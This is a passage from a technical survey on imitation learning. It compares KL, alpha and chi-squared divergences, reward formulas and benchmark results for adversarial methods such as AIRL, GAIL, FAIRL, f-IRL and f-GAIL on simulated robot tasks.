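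Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating how many distinct behaviours the demonstrations contain for a given state. Their estimates were between 1.0 and 1.23 for five simulation benchmarks, compared with 2.27 for the surgical task over the longer of two time horizons. When the demonstrations contain little more than one behaviour per state, even a policy with one peak has little to average or drop. The way each KL direction handles multiple behaviours then gives no strong reason to expect one to outperform the other.

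## What do alpha-divergences offer between the two KL directions?

Alpha-divergences are a family of f-divergences with one adjustable number, α, which gives reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. Between these values, the penalty is finite both for dropping one of the expert's behaviours and for doing something the expert never does. Intermediate values therefore look like a natural compromise for a designer who wants to avoid both the averaging of forward KL and the narrowness of reverse KL.

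### One formula for both directions

The alpha-divergence from the expert to the learner is

D_α(ρE‖ρπ) = (1 − Σ ρE^α ρπ^(1−α)) / (α(1−α)),

where the sum runs over state-action pairs. If the learner matches the expert, the sum is 1 and the divergence is zero.

The formula becomes 0/0 at α = 0 and α = 1, so the two KLs are its limits at those points. Each term of the sum equals ρπ u^α, and for small α, u^α is approximately 1 + α log u. The sum is then about 1 − α KL(ρπ‖ρE), so the formula is about KL(ρπ‖ρE)/(1 − α), which tends to reverse KL as α goes to 0. Near α = 1, writing each term as ρE u^(−(1−α)) gives forward KL in the same way.

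| α | Divergence | Formula | Fair-coin learner in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Chi-squared, divided by the expert's frequency | ½ Σ (ρE − ρπ)²/ρE | 0.095 |
| 0 | Reverse KL | Σ ρπ log(ρπ/ρE) | 0.087 |
| ½ | Squared Hellinger, doubled | 2 Σ (√ρE − √ρπ)² | 0.084 |
| 1 | Forward KL | Σ ρE log(ρE/ρπ) | 0.082 |
| 2 | Chi-squared, divided by the learner's frequency | ½ Σ (ρE − ρπ)²/ρπ | 0.080 |

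The values are close because every generator in the family has f″(u) = u^(α−2), which is 1 at u = 1 for every α. The choice of α therefore matters little once the learner is near the expert, but it can change which of two imperfect learners has the lower divergence. The policy that goes left with probability 0.87 has a lower divergence than the fair coin when α is below about 0.3, and the order reverses above that.

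Jensen-Shannon is not an alpha-divergence, because its f″(u) is 1/(2u(1 + u)), which is not a power of u. It behaves like forward KL where u is small and like reverse KL where u is large.

Some papers reverse the α scale. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) and *Bridging Maximum Likelihood and Adversarial Learning via α-Divergence* (2020) both put forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Replacing their α with 1 − α converts to the convention used here. The same replacement works when a paper uses the formula above but makes the learner's distribution the first argument.

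### Which errors does each α forbid?

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, studied how to approximate a complicated distribution with a simpler one, which is also the task of a restricted policy. If the expert does something with probability p and the learner never does it, this adds p/(1 − α) to the alpha-divergence. The opposite error, where the learner puts probability q on something the expert never does, adds q/α.

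When α is at or below 0, the penalty for doing something the expert never does is infinite, so the learner must avoid it entirely, a property Minka calls zero-forcing. When α is at or above 1, the penalty for dropping something the expert does is infinite, so the learner must give some probability to everything the expert does. Between 0 and 1, both penalties are finite and neither error is forbidden. If the expert makes an emergency stop 1% of the time, the penalty for dropping it is about 0.01 at α = 0, 0.02 at α = ½ and 0.1 at α = 0.9.

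Minka fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one. The fit changed smoothly with α, and fastest around α = ½. At large negative values of α, it covered only the peak with the most total probability, which was not necessarily the tallest.

Another of Minka's examples, which has an exact solution, uses two binary variables that are always equal. Both are 0 with probability ¼ and both are 1 with probability ¾, but the approximation must treat them as independent. For every α up to ½, including reverse KL at α = 0, the best approximation always sets both variables to 1. Above ½, each variable has some probability of being 0, which is 0.16 at α = ¾ and 0.25 at α = 1 (forward KL). At α = 1, the two combinations that never occur get a probability of 3/16 each, or 37.5% in total. A robot policy that chooses each joint's movement independently has the same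 restriction, so an intermediate α doesn't guarantee a compromise between the two KL directions.

### How much harm is a second behaviour worth?

In the three-action example, the learner must choose between always taking action a and a mixed policy that keeps both of the expert's behaviours but takes the harmful action c with probability q. The sum in the formula is 2^(−α) for "always a" and (1 − q)^(1−α) for the mixed policy. For α between 0 and 1, the larger sum gives the lower divergence, so the mixed policy wins when

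q < 1 − 2^(−α/(1−α)).

The threshold is 0.21 at α = ¼, 0.50 at α = ½ and 0.88 at α = ¾. The divergence at α = ½ is symmetric, like JS, and has the same threshold. In Ke and colleagues' bandit, where the noise level is q = 0.44, the preferred policy changes at α = 0.46.

These thresholds are very permissive if c is a crash. A designer who would accept c at most 5% of the time to keep both behaviours needs an α of about 0.07. For 1%, α has to be about 0.014, which is almost reverse KL. The divergence doesn't measure harm, so a crash counts the same as a harmless deviation.

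A value of α tuned on one task may also favour the opposite kind of policy on another. If the expert has K equally common behaviours instead of two, the 2 in the formula becomes K. With 16 behaviours and α = ½, the mixed policy has a lower divergence than a single-behaviour policy even if it takes the harmful action 93% of the time. In the steering example, where a single bell curve is fitted to peaks at −3 and +3, covering one peak gives a lower divergence than covering both until α reaches about 0.84.

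### The reward and its noise

The reward rule r′(u) = u f″(u) gives r′(u) = u^(α−1) for this family. The reward is therefore

r(u) = u^α/α,

up to a constant. Subtracting 1/α turns it into (exp(αℓ) − 1)/α, which tends to ℓ as α → 0 and equals u − 1 at α = 1.

A pair with ℓ = 5, which the expert visits about 148 times as often as the learner, gets a reward of 5 as α → 0, 24 at α = ½, 148 at α = 1 and about 11,000 at α = 2. With negative α, the extreme rewards are instead large negative ones, for pairs the learner visits much more often than the expert. At α = −1 the reward is −1/u, so a pair with ℓ = −5 gets −148.

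Large, rare rewards make the policy's updates noisy. The table uses the earlier bell-curve example, in which the learner's actions have the same spread as the expert's but a different average. Each cell gives the variance of the reward under the learner, followed in brackets by the strength of the correlation between an action's reward and its position. The stronger the correlation, the more clearly a batch of samples indicates which way to move the policy.

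| Learner's distance from the expert | α → 0, reward log u | α = ½, reward 2√u | α = 1, reward u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.9 (0.94) | 1.7 (0.76) |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.0 (1.00) | 2.5 (0.76) | 54 (0.27) |
| 3 standard deviations | 9.0 (1.00) | 3.6 (0.51) | 8,100 (0.03) |

The variance explodes between α = ½ and α = 1, but it is actually lowest at α = ½. The average of u under the learner is at most 1, so the variance of 2√u can never exceed 4, however far apart the two distributions are. The useful signal shrinks too, though, and the correlation falls steadily as α rises. (The perfect correlation at α → 0 is peculiar to bell curves of equal width, for which log u is a straight line.)

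Wang (2025) derives the same weighting by u^α in *APO*, a method for training language models, and concludes that a small α gives lower variance. But the comparison leaves out the factor 1/α, which also multiplies the gradient. Without that factor, both the noise and the signal vanish as α → 0. Kruszewski and colleagues, also working on language models, limit the noise by capping the reward, which slightly changes the divergence, as clipping does for forward KL.

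The noise also depends on whose samples the method averages over. *Bridging Maximum Likelihood and Adversarial Learning via α-Divergence* compares two estimators of the same gradient for generative models. The maximum-likelihood estimator has lower variance near forward KL, the adversarial estimator has lower variance near reverse KL, and a combination does better than either in between. Behavioural cloning benefits from the lower variance near forward KL because it averages over the expert's data, where forward KL gives every sample the same weight. For occupancy measures, however, the maximum-likelihood estimator needs the gradient of the learner's state frequencies, which expert data alone can't provide. Adversarial imitation has to average over the learner's samples, so it gets all the extra noise that a large α causes.

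### Chi-squared methods

The main imitation methods built on other members of the family use a chi-squared divergence. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaces adversarial training of a policy and a discriminator with learning a single function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for a given Q chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q. The reward implied by Q is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. Q therefore determines both the policy and the reward, so the algorithm only has to maximise one objective over Q.

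The choice of penalty on the implied reward determines the divergence. Garg and colleagues penalise the squared reward, averaged over the expert's data, which gives the chi-squared divergence with ρE in the denominator, or α = −1. The ideal reward is 2(1 − 1/u), which never exceeds 2 but falls to −198 at u = 0.01. They also list √u − 1 as the ideal reward for squared Hellinger, which matches the general formula at α = ½ apart from scale and a constant.

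This penalty made training unstable in tasks with continuous actions, so in practice Garg and colleagues applied it to the learner's data as well. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, showed that this changes the divergence. With equal weights on the two data sets, the method minimises the chi-squared divergence between the expert and the equal mixture M, which is proportional to

Σ (ρE − ρπ)²/(ρE + ρπ).

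This is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, the α = 2 member applied to ρE and M. It doesn't equal D_α(ρE‖ρπ) for any α. It stays bounded even if the learner's and expert's distributions don't overlap. The ideal reward is (u − 1)/(u + 1) divided by the penalty's weight c, so it lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = ½, the reward for a pair with u = 0.01 is −1.96 instead of −198.

The new penalty depends on the policy, so the policy's reward needs an extra term proportional to the squared reward. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a separate network to supply this term, but found that it made little difference, probably because the reward without it is a rescaled D, which still moves the policy towards the expert.

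Al-Hafez and colleagues also gave Q a fixed target for the expert's state-action pairs, which helped much more. Under the mixed penalty, learning Q is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a fixed reward of 1/c on the expert's data and −1/c on the learner's, so the largest possible Q is known in advance and can serve as that target. They also corrected IQ-Learn's assumption that the value is zero after an episode ends. LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods on six simulated locomotion tasks, but it combined so many changes that the results are weak evidence about the effect of the divergence itself.

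### Has anyone tested a range of α in control tasks?

There is very little direct evidence. No adversarial imitation study discussed here varies α step by step in a control task while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Ke et al. and Ni et al. tested only the two KL directions and Jensen-Shannon.

Garg and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing several divergences in IQ-Learn on LunarLander, a simple simulated landing task. They gave the learner one expert trajectory and no access to the environment, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. JS, squared Hellinger and chi-squared performed similarly, while KL did worse. They don't specify the direction of the KL. If it was forward KL, the result fits the idea that large values of α are too noisy. If it was reverse KL, performance did not change steadily with α, because chi-squared (α = −1) and squared Hellinger (α = ½) both did better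 than reverse KL, which lies between them. The evidence is weak in either case because it comes from a single small task without adversarial training.

*Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey et al., 2020) compared four divergences on control tasks: forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and the original GAN objective. With the standard discriminator outputs from *f-GAN*, both KL versions crashed in every environment because the policy gradients exploded. The forward KL reward was exponential in the network's output. The reverse KL reward was linear in that output, but the discriminator's loss contained an exponential. A fair test of α should therefore use the same classifier for every value, so that differences in the discriminator's loss don't obscure the effect of the reward.

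*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varied a parameter q over 1, 1.5 and 2 on four simulated robots. However, q is not equivalent to α, because it changes the entropy bonus and a different type of divergence, the Bregman divergence. On three of the robots, every setting reached the expert's score, though the policies' measured divergences from the expert differed considerably. A sweep of α on the same robots might also show little difference in scores, even if it changed how closely the policies matched the expert.

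*Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence* (2018) compared values of α in reinforcement learning by changing the divergence inside soft actor-critic, which normally uses reverse KL to fit its policy to a distribution computed from Q. On two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, α = ½ and α = +∞ consistently outperformed α = 0 (reverse KL). This suggests that reverse KL is not always the best choice for training a policy. However, the problem is easier than imitation in one important respect, because soft actor-critic can calculate the density ratio from Q and the policy, up to a constant, while an imitation learner has to estimate it with a classifier. The estimated ℓ is then exponentiated, and a larger α magnifies any error in it.

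## Which choice has worked best on control benchmarks?

No divergence has consistently beaten the others. In the largest comparison, AIRL's reverse KL reward did best when the demonstrations came from trained agents, and GAIL's JS reward did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. FAIRL's forward KL reward slightly outperformed AIRL's in the paper that introduced FAIRL, but came last in the larger comparison. The choice of divergence has often mattered less than the tuning, the training algorithm or the rules for ending an episode.

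Most of these studies use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a handful of its robots: HalfCheetah, Ant, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid. The expert is usually a policy trained with reinforcement learning on the task's true reward. Researchers normally hide that reward from the imitator and use it only for scoring.

### Does matching states matter more than the direction of the KL?

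In 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed two reasons why adversarial methods outperform behavioural cloning when demonstrations are scarce. One is that adversarial methods match the states the expert visits as well as the actions it takes there. The other is that reverse KL and JS are more mode-seeking than the forward KL that behavioural cloning minimises. They designed FAIRL to separate the two explanations. It was meant to minimise forward KL, as behavioural cloning does, but also match states, so a large lead over behavioural cloning would point to state matching.

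Each method was trained on every twentieth state-action pair from 4, 16 or 32 expert trajectories. With 1,000-step episodes, four trajectories leave only 200 pairs. The table gives average scores over three random seeds when the policy takes its most likely action in each state. It also includes DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches.

| Method | Trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper |
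|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Behavioural cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 32, plus labels | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that state matching, not the direction of the KL, explains most of the advantage over behavioural cloning. But FAIRL's idealised steps don't lower the forward KL, so its scores aren't evidence of how well a true forward KL method would perform.

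DAgger provides somewhat better evidence for the same conclusion. Like behavioural cloning, it minimises the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, but on states the learner visits. On Ant, this raised the score from 147 to 6,978. But DAgger also had far more data. The expert labelled 8,000 new states after each of 200 rounds, 1.6 million in total, while 32 trajectories contain about 1,600 pairs.

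In 2020, Ni and colleagues came closer to the comparison that FAIRL was meant to provide. Their f-IRL algorithm can minimise forward KL, reverse KL or JS between the learner's and the expert's state frequencies, with everything else unchanged. They trained each version on 1, 4 and 16 expert trajectories, with three seeds. The table gives the learner's score as a share of the expert's, averaged over the three amounts of data.

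| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| f-IRL, JS | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The forward KL version of f-IRL did far better than behavioural cloning, so Ghasemipour and colleagues' conclusion holds on these tasks without FAIRL. Some caution is needed because f-IRL's practical gradient is biased until the learner matches the expert.

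The three divergences scored almost the same on three of the four robots. Forward KL led on Ant, mainly because reverse KL did poorly with a single trajectory (0.63, against 0.82 for forward KL and 0.77 for Jensen-Shannon). With four trajectories, all three scored between 0.81 and 0.83. The forward direction alone doesn't explain the lead, since maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which minimises a forward KL over trajectories, scored only 0.54 on Ant with one trajectory.

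The training algorithm made a much larger difference than the choice of divergence. f-IRL and f-MAX can both minimise reverse KL, but their averages across the table are 0.88 and 0.66. The three versions of f-IRL, which each minimise a different divergence, all average between 0.88 and 0.90. Ni and colleagues found f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

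### How much of the ranking comes from tuning?

Ghasemipour and colleagues don't claim that FAIRL is better than AIRL, and say that in their experience either method can outperform the other on these tasks with enough tuning. They tried 16 combinations of settings for each method, on each task and with each amount of data, but the ranges of settings for AIRL and FAIRL didn't overlap. They also kept the version of each policy that earned the most true reward during training. This is common in benchmarks, but someone who needs imitation because no reward is available can't select a policy that way.

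FAIRL's lead over AIRL depends on how the trained policies chose their actions. FAIRL scored higher in 9 of the 12 combinations of task and data when the policies took their most likely action, and in all 12 when they sampled actions from their distributions. On Hopper with 32 trajectories, sampling reduced AIRL's score from 3,425 to 2,524 but FAIRL's only from 3,428 to 3,415.

This looks more like an effect of the settings than of the divergence. FAIRL's much larger reward multipliers reduced the relative weight of soft actor-critic's bonus for random behaviour. This probably made FAIRL's policies less random, so their performance dropped less when they had to sample their actions.

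In a comparison also published in 2019, Ke and colleagues trained reverse KL and JS versions of their algorithm on six MuJoCo tasks. Reverse KL reached a higher final score on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d.

Ke and colleagues mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2 to get past saddle points, and it may have had more influence than that weight suggests. HalfCheetah experts in the other two studies earn about 8 to 12 points per step, and a fifth of that is roughly 2. The JS reward differs by only 0.69 between a pair that the expert never visits and a perfect match. Unless the rewards were rescaled, ordinary reinforcement learning may explain much of the performance. The two versions also trained their discriminators with different losses, so the result is weak evidence about the divergence alone.

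### How a reward's sign changes the length of an episode

Episodes in Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid end when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah episodes always run for the full time. When episodes can end early, the total weight on state-action pairs is not fixed, so adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to an implicit reward of zero after an episode ends. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the learner from the expert, so D is 0.5 everywhere, and γ = 0.99. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.693 per step. A robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps collects a discounted total of 69.3, while one that falls after 50 steps collects 27.4. If the reward is log D instead, the totals are −69.3 and −27.4, so falling earns more.

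| Reward | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 | Likely effect early in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), GAIL | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.099 | Longer episodes |
| log D | −1.099 | −0.693 | −0.405 | Shorter episodes |
| log u, AIRL | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | Shorter episodes |
| −u log u, FAIRL | 0.347 | 0 | −1.386 | Longer episodes, if most learner pairs have u below 1 |

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but its average under the learner is minus the reverse KL. This average is negative until the learner matches the expert, so a poor learner can increase its total reward by ending the episode early.

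*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six tasks, with five expert trajectories and five seeds. The table shows results for six of the formulas, using policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A score of 1 matches the expert's performance.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker |
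|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| exp(D) | 1.11 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| log u | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −1/D | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length, all eight formulas did about equally well. They include JS, reverse KL and −1/D, which equals −1 − 1/u and so corresponds to the alpha-divergence with α = −1. On the four tasks where a fall can end the episode, success depended almost entirely on sign. The positive formulas did well, except for exp(D). Wang and Li suggest that its minimum of 1 per step gives too much reward to behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. D, D² and √D have similar shapes but start from 0, and all three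 succeeded.

These results also depend on the training algorithm. On BipedalWalker, AIRL's reward did very well with TD3 instead of PPO, although log D still failed. The pattern with PPO is still hard to explain by the choice of divergence, because it disappears when episodes have a fixed length.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, found nearly the opposite ranking on five small grid tasks, where the agent had to reach a goal or open a door and success ended the episode. Agents trained with GAIL's −log(1 − D) reward succeeded in 3% of runs in an empty room and never on the other four tasks. Agents succeeded in 83% to 100% of runs with log D and 91% to 100% with AIRL's reward, which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative.

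They explain GAIL's failure with a simple calculation. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, it can finish and collect a final 1. If it alternates between a wrong step and a right one forever, it collects γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²). This is more than the reward for finishing when γ is above about 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99. If wrong steps get a reward of −1 instead of 0, the loop's total is about −0.5 and finishing is better.

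Jena and colleagues also tried a constant reward of log 0.5, which does not depend on the demonstrations. Agents trained with it solved the empty room every time and, in a second task, reached a goal without touching lava in 65% of runs. Someone who saw only these scores might think the agents had learned from the expert.

Their neutral reward worked well on the grids and failed on several of Wang and Li's robots. Both results make sense if the reward is usually negative early in training, which encourages the agent to end episodes early. That helps on the grids, where the aim is to finish quickly, but hurts the robots, which can end an episode by falling over. Neither study therefore shows that reverse KL is better or worse than JS.

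### Correcting the length bias

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by giving the end of an episode its own reward. Each finished episode moves to an artificial absorbing state, which then repeats indefinitely. They add this state to both the expert's and the learner's recordings, so the discriminator can score it like any other state. If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state as well, the robot collects the same total reward whether or not it falls. Adding a constant to the reward has no effect, because the total weight is fixed again.

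The correction can work poorly when episodes have several possible endings. Reaching the goal and touching the lava lead to the same absorbing state, so only the last real step distinguishes them. Jena and colleagues tested a task where opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. Their version of the method succeeded in 26% of runs, compared with 97% for AIRL's reward without absorbing states. The result comes from three seeds and may partly reflect slow training, because the agent also had to learn the absorbing state's reward.

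A simpler approach is to make every episode the same length. In the most recent comparison of these rewards, published in 2025, Chirra and colleagues did this on MuJoCo but not on a set of simple arcade games, where fixed lengths significantly reduced performance.

The sign of the reward could also explain FAIRL's scores. If most of the learner's state-action pairs had negative log-ratios, FAIRL gave small positive rewards for staying upright and AIRL gave negative ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation assumes that episodes have equal length or a constant chance of ending, and they mention no correction for falls in their experimental details. FAIRL was ahead of AIRL on Ant and Walker2d with every amount of data, while the two were nearly level on HalfCheetah, where the robot can't end an episode. There was no similar gap on Hopper, but both methods were already close to DAgger's score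 there.

### The largest comparison

In 2021, Orsini and colleagues reported results from more than 500,000 trained agents. They used the five MuJoCo robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with machine-made demonstrations and once with human ones, for ten tasks in total. Each task had 11 demonstrations, again with only every twentieth pair kept.

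They drew dozens of settings at random for each agent instead of tuning every reward by hand. An agent's score was its average return over all of training, so fast learning counted as well as the final result. They compared rewards by the 95th percentile of their agents' scores, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

Without absorbing states, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), did much better than the others on tasks with variable episode lengths, but this advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added. AIRL's reward was then best on every task with machine-made demonstrations, and log D was only slightly worse. GAIL's reward did worse on Humanoid and the pen task. AIRL's reward minimises reverse KL and log D minimises a closely related divergence, which is consistent with this order.

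FAIRL did much worse than the other rewards in the first round of about 120,000 agents, so Orsini and colleagues left it out of the main experiment. Most of the gap came from off-policy algorithms, which reuse experience from earlier policies. However, Ghasemipour and colleagues had earlier got high scores with FAIRL and an off-policy algorithm. The two findings are compatible because Ghasemipour and colleagues searched a range of settings chosen for FAIRL, while Orsini and colleagues searched randomly over many settings shared by all the rewards, which favours rewards that work under most settings. The random search is probably the better guide for a user with limited time to tune.

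The study supports AIRL's reward formula more than the complete AIRL method. Adding the policy's log-probability to the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked poorly with soft actor-critic. The reward performed best with an ordinary discriminator.

Orsini and colleagues found it best to train the discriminator on as much of the learner's past data as possible. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of old and new policies, so even an ideal logit is not the log-ratio for the current policy. Training with the reward that gives reverse KL in theory may therefore minimise something slightly different in practice.

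Across these many agents, rescaling the robot's observations to a common range often had a much larger effect than the reward formula, and could help or hurt depending on the task. A designer has little reason to compare divergences before testing more than one scaling.

### Human demonstrations

On the door and hammer tasks, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), did better than AIRL's when the demonstrations came from people. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because JS is bounded, so it gives only a finite penalty for any mismatch between the learner and the demonstrations. An exact match may be impossible because people sometimes pause before acting, and their choices may depend on more than the current state. They could also end a demonstration when they thought the task was complete, while the learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps.

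For example, suppose a human expert always stops after 150 steps, and the learner continues for another 50 in states the expert never reached. Reverse KL is then infinite however well the learner imitates the first 150 steps, so it is the same for a good imitator and a bad one. If those 150 steps match perfectly, JS is 0.096. Forward KL is unbounded, but in the same case it is also finite, at 0.288, because it doesn't directly penalise behaviour that the expert never shows.

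The discriminator may matter more than the bound. Learning from human demonstrations worked better with smaller discriminator networks, lower learning rates and more regularisation, which suggests that a discriminator can easily learn to recognise a person's quirks. It would then give very low logits even to sensible behaviour. AIRL uses those logits directly as the reward, while −log(1 − D) is nearly flat in that range. PUGAIL, the regularisation method that did best on the two human tasks, is consistent with this explanation because it assumes that some of the learner's behaviour is already as good as the expert's.

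Two tasks are too few to settle the matter, and the data also had problems. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations were failures. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped before that point, so a policy could earn more reward by imitating them less closely. Wang and Li's scores above 1 have the same problem, because a learner that outscores its expert isn't necessarily a closer copy.

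### What experts with one behaviour can't reveal

We can learn very little about mode-seeking and mode-covering from these benchmarks, because most of the demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which tend to have only one behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues also gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. Any difference in scores must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training.

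The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states that GAIL can't handle demonstrations that contain several behaviours and averages over the expert's strategies. The MuJoCo results can't confirm this, and the InfoGAIL experiment is weak evidence for it.

A better benchmark would also need a score other than reward, because a policy that always passes an obstacle on the left can earn the same reward as one that uses both sides. In their 2026 tests of behavioural cloning, Datres and colleagues therefore measured how often the policy succeeded, what share of the expert's routes it completed at least once, and how evenly it used them. The last measure is the entropy of the successful routes divided by its maximum, log K for K routes.

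On a task with 16 routes, a policy that always succeeds by the same route would score 1 for success, 1/16 for coverage and 0 for evenness. One of Datres and colleagues' policies scored 0.48 for success, 1 for coverage and 0.95 for evenness. None of the adversarial comparisons on MuJoCo reports coverage or evenness, so we can't tell from them whether reverse KL makes a policy drop behaviours in practice or whether forward KL preserves them.

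## Can the divergence be learned instead of chosen?

No fixed divergence has consistently performed best, so some researchers have tried to learn one. f-GAIL trains a divergence together with the policy, moving it toward whichever divergence is currently largest. DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning) comes from a search over reward formulas that keeps those that train policies closest to the expert. Each method did better than most of the fixed choices in its own paper's experiments. But f-GAIL's criterion is hard to justify, and part of DAIL's advantage probably comes from the sign of its reward.

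### How f-GAIL represents a divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, start from the tangent-line bound on D_f, in which a function T scores each state-action pair and the policy's reward is f*(T). Other methods fix the conjugate f* in advance. In f-GAIL, f* is a small neural network that turns one number into another. T and f* are adjusted together to raise

expert's average of T − learner's average of f*(T),

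and the policy then takes a TRPO step to lower it, with a bonus for entropy.

The network represents an f-divergence only if f* is convex. Each layer receives the previous layer's output and, through a shortcut, the original input t. After every update, f-GAIL sets any negative weight on a previous layer's output to zero. This keeps the whole network convex in t, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

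The divergence must also be zero at a perfect match, so f(1) must be 0. Since f(1) is the largest value of t − f*(t), the smallest gap between f*(t) and t must be 0. f-GAIL estimates the smallest gap, δ, by gradient descent and replaces f*(t) with f*(t − δ/2) − δ/2. Suppose the network has learned t² + 1. Its smallest gap above t is δ = 0.75, at t = 0.5. The shifted function is (t − 0.375)² + 0.625, whose smallest gap is 0, at t = 0.875. It gives a quarter of the chi-squared divergence Σ (ρE − ρπ)²/ρπ.

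This procedure doesn't determine where the curve touches the line. T and f*(T) are equal at that point, so their value there is the reward for a perfectly matched pair. Adding a(u − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged but adds a to every reward, so f-GAIL's rewards can drift up or down without affecting its objective. This drift could change what the policy learns in tasks where a fall ends the episode.

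### Is the largest divergence the best one?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the largest divergence guides the learner best because it leaves the most room for improvement. The argument has some merit, because if the largest divergence in a set is small, the policy is close to the expert by every measure in the set.

However, the set has no largest member. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* points out that multiplying f by a constant multiplies the divergence by the same constant. In the running example, reverse KL is 0.087, but 100 times reverse KL is also an f-divergence, and its value is 8.7. Zhang and colleagues set no limit on the scale of f, so in practice the number and size of the gradient steps limit it. Changing only the scale has little effect on the policy, because TRPO restricts the size of the policy's steps. But the shape of f is also unrestricted. Even with f″(1)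 fixed at 1, f can curve arbitrarily sharply elsewhere.

A limit would solve this problem, but it could then determine which divergence is selected. Suppose we cap the total change in the slope of f, or equivalently the range of T. Any convex f is a combination of functions that are flat up to some ratio k and then rise, or fall until k and are then flat. The average of such a function under the learner is largest when k = 1, so the selected divergence is always total variation, ½ Σ |ρE − ρπ|, whatever the demonstrations look like. Its reward is ½ wherever u is above 1 and −½ wherever u is below 1, so the policy gets no information about the size of a mismatch.

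Large divergences can also be noisy. When the learner's bell curve is three standard deviations from the expert's, the alpha-divergence is 2.7 at α = ½, 4.5 for either KL and about 4,050 at α = 2. Choosing the largest would therefore select α = 2, even though the reward already has a variance of 8,100 at α = 1.

### Results on six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared f-GAIL with behavioural cloning (BC), GAIL, GAIL started from a cloned policy, AIRL and the reverse KL version of Ke and colleagues' algorithm. They didn't test FAIRL or any other adversarial forward KL method. Each score is the average of five training runs, and each demonstration contains about 50 state-action pairs.

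| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | AIRL | Ke et al., reverse KL | f-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 2,211 | 4,047 | 2,276 | 3,194 | 4,481 | 4,501 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,027 | 4,340 | 4,501 | 2,952 | 4,445 | 4,501 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,129 | 1,413 | 2,328 | 1,200 | 2,996 | 3,593 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 848 | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 | 5,657 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,018 | 3,816 | 4,599 | 4,507 | 5,148 | 5,657 |
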